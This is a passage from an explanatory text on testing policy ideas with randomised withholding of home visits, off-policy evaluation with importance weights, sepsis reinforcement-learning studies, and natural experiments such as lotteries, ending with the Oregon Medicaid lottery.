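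For the agency, this means withholding visits from 50 of 1,000 fragile patients. If the concept is right, about 15 of the 50 will return to hospital, compared with 7 or 8 if visits do nothing. The table shows the effect of withholding visits from larger shares of patients. The standard error is for the return rate among unvisited patients, and the last column gives the extra readmissions the test would cause if the concept is right.

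| Share withheld | Unvisited patients | Returns if the concept is right | Returns if visits do nothing | Standard error | Extra readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | 6.5 points | 7.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 15 | 4.6 points | 15 |
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 30 | 3.2 points | 30 |
| 50% | 500 | 150 | 75 | 2.0 points | 75 |

The agency can learn a good deal from fifty patients. If 15 of them return, the odds on the concept against the sceptic's account rise by a factor of about 37, and if seven return, they fall by a factor of about 33. A count of 11 would barely change the odds, and even if the concept is right, there is about a one in seven chance that 11 or fewer patients will return.

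The amount of evidence and the harm to patients both depend on how many patients go without a visit, not on how quickly the agency reaches that number. Withholding visits from 5% of patients in each of four intakes of 1,000 leaves the same 200 patients unvisited as withholding them from 20% of one intake, and causes the same 30 extra readmissions if the concept is right. Spreading the test over four intakes takes longer, but the agency can stop early if the answer becomes clear, provided it has written down beforehand what would count as clear.

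A policy based on the concept would never send a nurse to patients who are not fragile, so testing its prediction for them means adding visits at random. This reverses Hanson's ordering of harms, because an unneeded visit wastes a nurse's hour while a missing one may put somebody back in hospital. The agency could therefore randomise more of these patients, and it would need to because the difference to be detected is small. If visits halve everyone's risk, as the rival account holds, the return rate would be 5% with a visit instead of 10%. With 50 visited patients, the standard error would be about 4 points, nearly as large as that difference.

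Staff must also record which visits the draw withheld. A reader of Hanson's proposal asked whether traders would need to bet on what happens when the rejection is random, since organisations also reject changes for ordinary reasons. Patients, too, can miss a visit for reasons other than the draw. Those whom the nurse could not find, or who refused to see her, may differ from the rest, and adding them to the 50 would bring back the bias that the draw removed. Hanson had earlier described a cleaner design, in which the organisation rolls two dice and, if both come up one, tosses a coin to decide. Forecasts about what happens after a double one then concern decisions made only by the coin.

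### How trust removes the evidence

Unless some visits are decided at random, the evidence about unvisited patients shrinks as staff come to trust the concept. Suppose nurses visit 60% of fragile patients when the agency first hears of the concept, 90% a year later, and 99% the year after that. The number of unvisited patients per 1,000 fragile patients falls from 400 to 100 to 10. The last ten are also the least typical, because by then a patient misses a visit only when something unusual has happened.

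The staff may not notice the loss, because about 15% of visited patients still return to hospital each month, as the concept predicts. Meanwhile the older records go out of date. Nobody would find out if a new drug or a better clinic cut the return rate without visits from 30% to 15%, which would make the visits pointless.

The missing evidence also becomes harder to collect as staff come to trust the concept. Staff who are unsure about home visits may readily agree to a draw, but once they are convinced, withholding a visit will seem to them like withholding treatment. The agency should therefore begin the draw when it adopts the concept and record each patient's probability of getting a visit. Anyone who later reweights the records will need those probabilities.

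### Choosing the probabilities

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) study how to set these probabilities when the records will later be used to evaluate a different policy, in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. They call the policy used while collecting the records the logging policy, and the one being evaluated the target policy. They look for the logging policy that makes the later estimate as accurate as possible. Their main example is a streaming service that chooses which playlist or podcast to recommend.

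The best choice depends on what the designer already knows. Someone who knows neither the target policy nor how often each action succeeds should give every action the same probability, which protects best against the worst case. Someone who knows only the target policy should run that policy. If she also knows the success rates, she should make the probability of each action proportional to

π(a) × √μ(a),

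where π(a) is the target policy's probability of taking action a and μ(a) is the action's success rate. Suppose users accept one recommendation 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the target policy shows the popular one only 10% of the time. The formula gives weights of 0.1 × √0.9 = 0.095 and 0.9 × √0.1 = 0.285, so the best logging policy shows the popular recommendation 25% of the time. Users therefore get better recommendations while the service collects its records than they would under the target policy itself.

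If the target policy always takes the same action, the best logging policy is the target policy itself. But the agency wants to compare always visiting with never visiting, so it needs some patients who are visited and some who aren't. Douglas and colleagues relate their formula to Neyman allocation, a rule from survey sampling that gives more observations to groups whose outcomes vary more. If the concept's percentages are right, that rule would leave 56% of fragile patients without a visit, and the standard error of the gap between the groups would be about 2.6 points. Withholding visits from 5% of fragile patients would give a standard error of 6.6 points, and withholding them from 20% would give 3.5. Going from 5% to 20% would nearly halve the error and lead to about 22 more readmissions. Going from 20% to 56% would reduce the remaining error by only a quarter and lead to another 54 readmissions.

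Choosing all options with equal probability wastes many more records when there are many options. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 items and a target policy that recommended only the ten best. When the logging policy concentrated on the ten items with the highest estimated success rates, 1,000 records gave as accurate an answer as 100,000 records from a policy that chose uniformly. For services that cannot use the ideal policy, they suggest favouring the options that currently look best while still sometimes choosing the others. An agency choosing among dozens of combinations of visits, phone calls and clinic appointments could do the same.

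However, accuracy alone is a poor guide when records are few. An option that comes up very rarely can make the estimate so erratic that leaving it out reduces the average error. The estimate becomes steadier because it no longer contains information about that option. Douglas and colleagues therefore limit their main results to logging policies that give some probability to every action the target policy might take. The agency should likewise set a minimum probability for the alternative it most needs to learn about, even if a formula would leave that alternative out.

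### When random choice is acceptable

Choosing at random is easiest when visits are scarce. If the agency can make only 800 visits for 1,000 fragile patients, 200 will go without. Drawing lots among all 1,000 gives the agency a fair comparison without cancelling any visits. The draw is worse than letting staff choose only if staff could have picked out the patients who would benefit most, and they can't use the concept to do that among fragile patients. Public bodies sometimes hold such lotteries just to be fair, and researchers can learn from those too.

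Randomising near-ties also loses very little, because these patients are on the borderline of the written definition and staff would be content either way. But the results apply only to borderline patients. A visit that does nothing for them might still help somebody who is clearly fragile, and the agency would be wrong to extend the finding without testing it.

Where there is neither a shortage nor a near-tie, the agency must weigh the expected harm against what it might learn. Staff who think the concept and the sceptic's account are equally likely should expect the 50 withheld visits to cause 3.75 readmissions. If the sceptic turns out to be right, the agency can stop making 1,000 useless visits at every intake and use the nurses elsewhere. As evidence for the concept builds up, the expected harm rises towards 7.5 readmissions and there is less to learn, so the share withheld should fall.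 Withholding a small share may still be worthwhile if the clinic, the drugs or the patients keep changing.

Some patients, such as one who needs a nurse to give her insulin, should always get their visits, because staff already know what will happen if nobody comes. The agency can leave these patients out of the draw under a rule written in advance, though the results will then not apply to them. It should also submit the draw to an ethics committee and tell patients about it, since they bear the risk.

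Random choice is hardest to defend for a single large decision, such as whether to close a hospital. A 5% chance of taking the less favoured option could still give forecasters an incentive to be honest, because the scoring rule works on expected payments and does not need many cases. But the decision would produce only one outcome, which is weak evidence about either option, and the town would face a 5% chance of living with what the agency believed to be the worse choice.

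## Estimating untaken actions from records of past decisions

An agency that has never assigned home visits at random may still have years of records in which nurses visited some fragile patients and not others. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how patients would have fared under another, such as visiting everyone or nobody. This doesn't require withholding a visit from any patient. But staff had reasons for choosing whom to visit, and the method works only if the records contain those reasons.

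### Reweighting past patients

Suppose the records cover 1,000 fragile patients, half of them severely ill when they left hospital and half mildly ill. Nurses gave priority to the severe cases.

| | Visited | Of whom returned | Not visited | Of whom returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 90 (18%) | 500 | 120 (24%) |

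The bottom row shows a gap of 6 points, well short of the 15 the concept predicts. But four-fifths of the visited patients were severely ill, compared with one-fifth of the others, so the raw rates are mostly a comparison of sicker people who got a visit with healthier people who did not. Among severe patients the gap is 20 points, and among mild ones it is 10.

To correct for this, the agency works out each patient's propensity, which is the probability that a patient like her would get the action she got. A severe patient had a 0.2 chance of going without a visit, so each of the 100 who did stands in for five severe patients. A mild patient had a 0.8 chance, so each of those 400 stands in for 1.25. The estimated return rates are then

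without visits: (40 × 5 + 80 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 30%

with visits: (80 × 1.25 + 10 × 5) / 1,000 = 15%,

which are the concept's own predictions.

The general method is called importance sampling. Write b(a | x) for the probability that staff took action a with a patient of kind x, and π(a | x) for the probability that the target policy would take it. Each patient i, with outcome yᵢ, gets the weight

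wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ),

and the estimate is

V = (1/n) Σ wᵢyᵢ.

For a policy of never visiting, visited patients get a weight of zero and the others get one over their propensity. Among patients of kind x, the weighted outcome averages

Σₐ b(a | x) × [π(a | x) / b(a | x)] × E[Y(a) | x] = Σₐ π(a | x) × E[Y(a) | x].

The staff's probabilities cancel, much as the company's did when it divided a forecaster's score by the probability of choosing the option it took, leaving the average outcome under the target policy. The left side uses E[Y(a) | x] as the average outcome for patients of kind x who actually got action a. This is correct only if, among patients of the same kind, the choice of action was unrelated to their prospects.

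Weighting costs precision, because a few heavily weighted patients can dominate the result. The effective sample size is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision. For "no visit" it is 1,000² / (100 × 5² + 400 × 1.25²) = 320, although 500 patients went without a visit. The standard error of the 30% estimate is about 2.6 points, where 500 equally weighted patients would have given about 2.

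The same records can score any policy that depends only on severity:

| Policy | Patients whose care matched it | Estimated return rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff actually did | 1,000 | 21% | 1,000 |
| Visit only severe patients | 800 | 20% | 800 |
| Visit everyone | 500 | 15% | 320 |
| Visit nobody | 500 | 30% | 320 |
| Visit only mild patients | 200 | 25% | 200 |

The records contain the most evidence about policies close to what staff already did. They contain the least evidence about reversing the staff's priorities, because only 200 patients happened to get the care they would get under that policy.

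### If nobody had recorded severity

Suppose the records had no column for severity. Half of all patients got a visit, so every propensity would appear to be 0.5 and every weight would be 2. The method would return 18% with a visit and 24% without, the same misleading figures as the raw rates. Staff had written down earlier that a gap between 11 and 19 points would fit the concept. They would find a gap of 6 points, with a standard error of about 2.6, and wrongly count it against the concept.

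They would see no sign of the error in the output. The effective sample size for "no visit" would rise from 320 to 500, so the analysis would look more trustworthy than the correct one. More records would make the wrong answer more precise without correcting it.

Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) give the general condition in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*. Records can determine a policy's value only if patients who are indistinguishable in them should have the same weight for each action. Among unvisited patients, the right weights are 5 for severe cases and 1.25 for mild ones, so a file that omits severity does not meet this condition.

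The same condition makes some omissions harmless. If nurses had visited severe and mild patients at the same rate, the weights for "visit everyone" and "visit nobody" would not depend on severity, and the agency could estimate the results of both policies without knowing severity. It would still need severity to evaluate "visit only severe patients", because that policy treats the two groups differently. Likewise, to evaluate a policy of visiting only patients who fit the concept "fragile", the agency needs records detailed enough to show who would have met the definition on the day they left hospital.

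### Weights, outcome models and a combination

The plain estimate is right on average when the propensities are right, but it can be wildly off in any one set of records. If a patient with a propensity of 0.001 returns to hospital, she gets a weight of 1,000 and adds 100 percentage points to the estimate by herself. The self-normalised form divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

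V = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose a draw had fixed the propensities at 0.2 and 0.8, but by chance 110 severe patients instead of 100 went without a visit, and 44 of them returned. The plain estimate would rise from 30% to 32%, because it counts the extra patients' returns without adjusting for the larger number of patients. The self-normalised estimate would be 30.5%. It always stays between 0% and 100% and usually varies less than the plain estimate, but it has a bias that shrinks as the number of records grows.

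An outcome model avoids weights altogether. The agency fits a model m(x, a) that predicts the return rate for each kind of patient under each action, then averages its predictions over everyone:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) × m(xᵢ, a).

In the example, the model would predict 40% for severe patients without a visit and 20% for mild ones, which again averages 30%. These estimates are steady because the method doesn't divide by small numbers. However, where records are sparse, the estimates depend on the model's assumptions.

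Suppose nurses had visited every severe patient, so that the records contain no severe patient without a visit. The true return rate without visits is still 30%, but all three methods would underestimate it. The plain estimate would be 10%, which is equivalent to assuming that none of the missing severe patients returned. The self-normalised estimate would be 20%, which is equivalent to assuming that they returned as often as mild patients. A model that assumed the same 10-point benefit for everyone would give 25%. The effective sample size would look adequate at 400, but the average weight would reveal the problem, because it would be 0.5 when it should be close to 1.

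A model also tends to overestimate the value of any policy chosen by using it, because the search favours actions whose results the model overestimates. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, measured this with policies for prescribing anti-clotting drugs, learned from the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Across about 450 training runs, the policies' own models assigned them values 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separately fitted evaluation model.

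The doubly robust estimate starts from an outcome model and uses the weights to correct its errors:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) × m(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ × (yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

Suppose the model ignores severity and predicts that 24% of all patients would return without a visit. The actual return rate was 16 points higher among the 100 unvisited severe patients and 4 points lower among the 400 unvisited mild ones. With the correct weights of 5 and 1.25, the corrections are 100 × 5 × 0.16 = 80 and 400 × 1.25 × (−0.04) = −20. Together they add 60 returns per 1,000 patients, raising the estimate from 24% to 30%.

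| Outcome model | Propensities | Estimated return rate without visits |
|---|---|---|
| Right (40% severe, 20% mild) | Right (0.2 and 0.8) | 30% |
| Right | Wrong (0.5 for everyone) | 30% |
| Wrong (24% for everyone) | Right | 30% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24% |

The agency can therefore get the right answer if either the model or the propensities are correct. If the records omit severity, both are wrong, because neither can account for it. Extreme weights also make the correction term erratic, so a doubly robust estimate from few usable records may be little better than the model's estimate alone. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends reporting several estimators but treating their agreement only as a diagnostic, since they share assumptions that could bias them all in the same way.

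### Sequences of decisions

So far each patient has needed one decision. Suppose instead that the agency decides each morning, for ten days, whether to send a nurse. The weight for a patient's whole history is the product of the daily weights:

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | xₜ) / b(aₜ | xₜ).

If the target policy always prescribes one particular action, a single mismatch sets the product to zero. If staff had a one-half chance of making the prescribed choice on any given day, a record would match the policy on all ten days with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Of 10,000 patients, about 10 would have a nonzero weight, and each of those weights would be 1,024. One more return to hospital among those patients would raise the estimate by about 10 percentage points.

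Over 20 days, the chance falls to about one in a million, and probably no record would match the prescribed choices throughout. If staff made the prescribed choice 90% of the time, about 3,500 of the 10,000 records would match for ten days. Errors in the propensities also multiply. If the estimated propensities for one kind of patient are all 10% too low, those patients' weights will be nearly three times what they should be after ten steps.

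Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, show that dividing the same records into shorter time steps can leave much less usable data for evaluating a policy. They divided intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, into steps of one, two, four or eight hours. For one family of learned policies, the effective sample size on the test patients was between 306 and 341 with eight-hour steps, and between 26 and 50 with one-hour steps.

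These figures include two common adjustments. Sun and Tang capped the largest weights, which reduces their influence but biases the estimate. They also softened each policy, so that it followed its own recommendation 90% of the time and otherwise chose as the doctors had. A mismatched step then multiplies a record's weight by 0.1 instead of zero. The softened policy is easier to evaluate, but it differs slightly from the proposed policy.

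When Sun and Tang compared candidate policies, the ones with the smallest effective sample sizes had estimated survival close to 100%, and the estimates fell as the effective sample size grew. Choosing the policy with the best score therefore tends to select one based on very little evidence. To prevent this, Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size before choosing, but they set it by judgement.

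Even a short sequence of decisions can leave few usable records. The stroke patients in Rhee's study had only two decision points, but doctors chose among six treatments and gave the most common one about 35 times as often as the least common. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the cohort, or roughly 94 of 44,894 patients.

### The sepsis policies of 2018

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they often disagree about the doses. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and others published the AI Clinician, a system that learned a dosing policy from hospital records by reinforcement learning, which searches for the actions that lead to the highest total reward. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined how far anyone could trust evaluations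 of such systems. Three people co-wrote both papers.

Gottesman and colleagues used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It earned +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 clusters, learned a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluated it on the other 20%. They repeated this with 50 random splits.

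Of the 3,855 patients in each test set, on average only about 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step and so counted toward the estimate. These patients had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, or about 15 hours, while the average patient stayed for 13 intervals, or just over two days. A shorter stay has fewer steps at which the doctors' treatment can differ from the policy's, so the matching records came mostly from patients who left or died early. Even a policy of always taking the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients, who had stayed for six intervals on average.

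The estimators gave very different values. Without self-normalisation, the estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The outcome model gave about 70, even though, given the usual length of stay and a discount for later rewards, a value of 50 would have meant that no patient died. The doctors' policy had a value of about 30. A self-normalised doubly robust estimate appeared to favour the learned policy, but it included some of the outcome model's overestimate, and the advantage disappeared when Gottesman and colleagues used self-normalised weights without a model.

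With those weights, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. The only patients who matched that policy had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and they were at lower risk to begin with. The estimate was wrong for the same reason as the 20% figure in the example where no severe patient went without a visit.

Instead of using weights, some researchers had plotted death rates against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose a policy recommended. The plots were U-shaped, with the lowest death rates where doctors had given the recommended dose, which seemed to favour the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plots for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. The plots for all three policies were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

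They traced this to the way the doses had been grouped. Most recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses given, so for most patients the difference between the given dose and the recommended dose was nearly the same as the given dose itself. The plots mainly showed that doctors gave more drugs to sicker patients, who died more often.

The policies were unstable. With 100 clusters, four reruns that differed only in the clustering's random starting point matched the first run on 26% of treatment choices. Learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured an option it had almost no data on. Gottesman and colleagues advised researchers to consider only actions that doctors had taken often enough to evaluate, and only policies close to existing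 practice.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended their AI Clinician against a separate critique in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that weighting makes a no-drug policy look good because it keeps only the healthiest patients. They denied that this explained their own results, since the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors on average than doctors had given. That is a fair answer to the charge that the system simply favoured no treatment, but it doesn't settle which patients received most of the weight, because short stays are more likely than long ones to match a policy, whatever doses it recommends.

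Komorowski and colleagues also reported that in 513 of the system's 750 patient states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This rules out the most unusual recommendations, but an action with a propensity of 5% still gets a weight of 20, and two such actions in a row get a weight of 400. The researchers said that they had tested the system only on past records and that it was far from ready to direct treatment.

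### Clinical practice in 2025 and 2026

Later studies of this kind have been larger and more careful. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues studied when doctors should add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025). They learned a rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of the patients in the test, but doctors had given it to 31%.

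Self-normalised importance sampling estimated that the rule would do better than the doctors in the outside records. Among 628 held-out patients from the original hospitals, the estimate was too imprecise to show which did better. In a second analysis, which adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying were 19% lower when doctors had acted as the rule recommended. But among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, the recommended and actual start times fell in the same hour for only 14%. The mortality result was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps or gave each part of the reward equal weight. A fairly modest unrecorded difference between patients could also explain it. They call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

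Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use the study to teach clinicians how to appraise such research. They note that the records left out antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection, both of which could affect treatment and survival. In randomised trials, vasopressin and similar drugs reduced the risk of death by an estimated 5%, with a confidence interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. The study's 19% cut in the odds of death means a smaller cut in the risk when deaths are this common, so the two results are closer than they look, but Murray and colleagues still consider the benefit larger than they would expect. They treat off-policy evaluation as a way to generate hypotheses.

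According to the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, another study of past records indicates that the severity of shock drives outcomes more than any fixed deadline for starting the drug. Severity could therefore be a confounder. If doctors decide when to start vasopressin based on signs of severity that the records miss, differences in outcomes may be attributed to a timing rule when they are due to differences between patients.

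A randomised trial may soon show whether starting vasopressin earlier helps. The Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial compares adding vasopressin at a lower and a higher norepinephrine dose. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a lower threshold of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Under the learned rule, half of patients would have started vasopressin at 0.2 or below. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT06217562* gives 31 July 2027 as the deadline for reporting results. Because the trial tests a simple threshold and not the learned rule, it cannot show whether the rule picks the right hour for each patient.

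Researchers keep producing new policies from old records. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) learned a steroid policy from one hospital database and validated it on another. *Smart Imitator* reports that its best sepsis policy would cut mortality from 21.4% to 11.9%. The effective sample size for that policy was 860, about 2% of the 37,915 for the doctors' own policy.

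Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate doctors' choices among 25 combinations of doses. The model proposes several treatments, and a separate program picks the one with the highest estimated value. The explanation comes only after this choice, so a persuasive rationale can't influence it. Because the model gives an exact probability for every option, Pei and colleagues can calculate the weights, which they couldn't do with free-text advice. Their policy scored better than the doctors' on a doubly robust estimate, but they acknowledge that imitating doctors does not guarantee enough past cases for every action the policy selects.

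Zhao's review describes the field as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". It suggests steps to take before a full trial, such as silent deployment, in which a system makes recommendations that staff do not see. The agency could test the concept this way for a month to learn how often the concept's recommendations differ from staff decisions, and for which patients. But the agency would still see only the outcomes of the actions staff chose.

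### Assumptions and the signs of failure

Besides a well-defined action and no spillovers, the estimates rest on four assumptions. Some failures leave traces in the records and others do not.

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| The records contain every confounder | None in the records themselves |
| Every action under judgement had some chance in every kind of case (overlap) | Propensities near zero, a few patients with most of the weight, or an average weight well below 1 |
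| The propensities are correct | Recorded traits still differ between the groups after weighting |
| The world has not changed | Recent results differ from older ones for actions still in use; no sign for abandoned actions |

Staff should check overlap by looking at the full distribution of weights as well as the effective sample size, which did not reveal the absence of severe patients in the earlier example. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) adds a check by experts who know the cases. They review the observations whose removal would change the estimate most. If the estimate depends on one patient, a doctor may notice that the patient had an unusual condition or that her dose was entered wrongly.

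Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when past data do not cover the actions a policy would take, no method can reliably improve on current practice without further assumptions.

The agency can check its propensities by seeing whether weighting makes the visited and unvisited groups alike. With the correct weights, severe patients make up half of the unvisited group, as they do among all 1,000 patients. If the agency used a propensity of 0.5 for everyone, they would make up only a fifth, and the agency could see the error if severity had been recorded. If a random draw decided who got a visit, the agency knows the propensities without estimating them.

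Rhee's study suggests another way to check whether an analysis has adjusted for how ill patients were at the start. Its outcome score, based on disability three months after the stroke, reflected patients' initial condition as well as their treatment. Rhee predicted each patient's score from what was known before treatment and subtracted the prediction. If the analysis had already adjusted for initial condition, this should have lowered every policy's value by the same amount and left the differences between policies unchanged. Instead, the learned policy's advantage over the doctors fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. Chance may account for some of the change, but part of the original advantage was probably due to differences between patients.

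Changes over time are easy to detect for actions that staff still take. If visited patients used to return at 15% and now return at 10%, the old records are out of date. But if nurses now visit every fragile patient, they can detect a change in the return rate of unvisited fragile patients only by withholding some visits at random.

Calculations can show how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn the result, but only people who know how the decisions were made can say what it might be. The agency should ask its nurses why they visited some patients and not others. If nurses skipped patients whose daughters had moved in to help, and the records omit this, unvisited patients will look healthier than they would otherwise, so the estimated benefit of visits will be too small. If nurses instead skipped patients who lived in remote places, far from help, the estimate will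 be too large. The agency can also use the nurses' answers to decide what to start recording.

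## Using lotteries and other choices made by chance

Chance sometimes decides which patients get a visit. For example, the agency might have had too few nurses one month and drawn names. Researchers call this a natural experiment because chance, rather than the merits of each case, decided who got which action. It lets the agency estimate the effect of visits without knowing every reason behind its staff's decisions.

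### Where to look

Scarcity is the most common reason for choosing by chance, so the agency should look for months when demand for visits exceeded supply and check whether staff drew lots to decide who got one. "First come, first served" does not count as chance, because people who apply early tend to be better organised or more worried than people who apply late.

A rota can work like a lottery. Suppose one discharge coordinator sends nurses to visit 70% of her patients and a colleague sends them to 40% of his. If patients go to whichever coordinator is on duty, their chance of a visit depends partly on the day they happen to leave hospital.

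Software is a newer source. A scheduling program with 30 visits to give to 34 patients with equal risk scores has to break the tie somehow, and some programs do it at random. Athey, Imbens and Ji, in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026), credit Narita and Yata with the observation that any known decision rule with a random element or a threshold is itself an experiment, because anyone can work out from the rule how likely each case was to get each action. (Thresholds need a different kind of comparison.)

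Staff can test the concept using a lottery held years before anyone had heard of fragile recovery. They label each entrant using only what was known before the draw, then estimate the effect of visits separately for fragile patients and for others.

### Dividing by the gap in visits

Suppose 400 fragile patients entered a draw for 200 home visits:

| | Patients | Visited | Returned to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
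| Won | 200 | 160 (80%) | 36 (18%) |
| Lost | 200 | 20 (10%) | 57 (28.5%) |

Nurses never reached 40 of the winners, and 20 losers got a visit anyway, perhaps because a family doctor insisted. Comparing the 180 patients who were visited with the 220 who were not would be misleading, because the draw did not decide who was in those two groups. Suppose the unreached winners mostly lived alone, and 18 of the 40 returned to hospital, while three of the 20 visited losers did. Then 21 of the 180 visited patients returned (12%), compared with 72 of the 220 unvisited ones (33%). The 21-point gap includes the extra risk of the patients nurses couldn't reach.

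The draw itself allows a fairer comparison. Because it was random, the losers should include about 40 patients whom nurses would not have reached even if they had won, and about 18 of those should have returned. Likewise, the winners should include about 20 patients who would have got a visit even if they had lost. Subtracting both kinds leaves the patients whose visit depended on the draw:

| Kind of patient | Number in each group | Returns among winners | Returns among losers |
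|---|---|---|---|
| Visited whether they win or lose | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Visited only if they win | 140 | 15 | 36 |
| Not visited either way | 40 | 18 | 18 |
| All | 200 | 36 | 57 |

Winning can't have changed the outcome for patients whose care it did not change. The 21 extra returns among the losers must therefore come from the 140 patients in the middle row, and 21/140 is 15%. The same answer comes from dividing the gap in returns by the gap in visits. Write Z for the draw, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, A for the visit and Y for a return to hospital. Then

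effect = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0]) = (18% − 28.5%) / (80% − 10%) = −15 points.

Economists call Z an instrumental variable: something that changes who gets the action and has no other connection with the outcome.

The estimate of 15 points matches the concept's prediction, but it isn't precise. Chance typically shifts the 10.5-point gap in returns by about 4.2 points, and dividing by 0.7 gives the estimate a standard error of about 6 points. The range within two standard errors runs from 3 to 27 points. It excludes the sceptic's figure of zero but includes benefits below 5 points, which staff had said would not justify the nurses' time.

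Poor take-up makes this worse, because the number of patients the agency needs is inversely proportional to the square of the gap in visits. With a 70-point gap, it needs about twice as many patients (1/0.7²) as it would if everybody followed the draw. With a 25-point gap, it would need 16 times as many.

### Whom the estimate describes

In 1994 Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist named this quantity the local average treatment effect. It is the average effect on compliers, the people whose action depended on the draw. Here, 140 of every 200 patients are compliers, and they differ from the rest. Their return rate without a visit was 26%, compared with 45% among the patients nurses could not reach.

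The draw gives no evidence about what visits would do for the other 60, because nobody saw how the 40 unreachable patients would fare with a visit or how the 20 who always got one would fare without it. If each of those missing return rates could be anything from 0% to 100%, the average effect of visiting all fragile patients could be anywhere from a 2-point harm to a 28-point benefit, even before allowing for chance. An agency can use the 15-point estimate directly if it plans to offer visits in the same way again, but not to decide whether to hire outreach workers to find the 40 unreachable patients.

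The agency can't identify individual compliers, because a winner who was visited might have been visited anyway, but it can describe compliers on average. If winning raises the visit rate by 35 percentage points among patients over 80 and by 70 points among all entrants, then the share of patients over 80 is half as large among compliers as among all entrants.

Differences in take-up matter when the agency tests whether visits help fragile patients more than others. Suppose a visit cuts everyone's risk of return by 10 points, but winning the lottery raises visits by 70 points among fragile patients and by only 30 points among the rest. Winning will then cut returns by 7 points in the first group and 3 in the second, which looks like support for the concept even though visits help both groups equally. Dividing each group's gap in returns by its gap in visits gives the correct effect of 10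 points in both, though each estimate describes only the compliers in that group.

### The Oregon health insurance lottery

In 2008 Oregon had money to add about 10,000 adults to a programme within Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for Americans on low incomes. It expected far more applicants, so it opened a list for five weeks, took 89,824 names and drew winners in eight rounds, giving them the chance to apply. Only about 60% of those selected sent back the forms, and about half of those who did were ineligible, mostly because they earned too much. About 30% of winners enrolled.

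Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues (2012), in *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, followed 29,834 people who had won the lottery and 45,088 who had not. They filed their analysis plan before looking at the winners' outcomes. Over the study period, 14.1% of the losers were on Medicaid at some point, and winning raised that share by 25.6 percentage points. Among the losers, 6.7% had a hospital admission other than for childbirth, and the rate among winners was 0.54 points higher. Dividing that difference by 0.256 gives the effect of coverage on people who got Medicaid because they won, which was to raise their chance of an admission by 2.1 points, or about 30%. Coverage also made them 21 points more likely to have seen a doctor as an outpatient in the previous six months, and 6.4 points less likely to have a medical bill sent to a debt collector.

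Baicker, Taubman and colleagues (2013, *The Oregon Experiment*) interviewed and examined 12,229 of the entrants in and around Portland about two years after the lottery. Among the losers, 30% screened positive for depression. Medicaid cut that rate by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 17). They found no significant change in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar.

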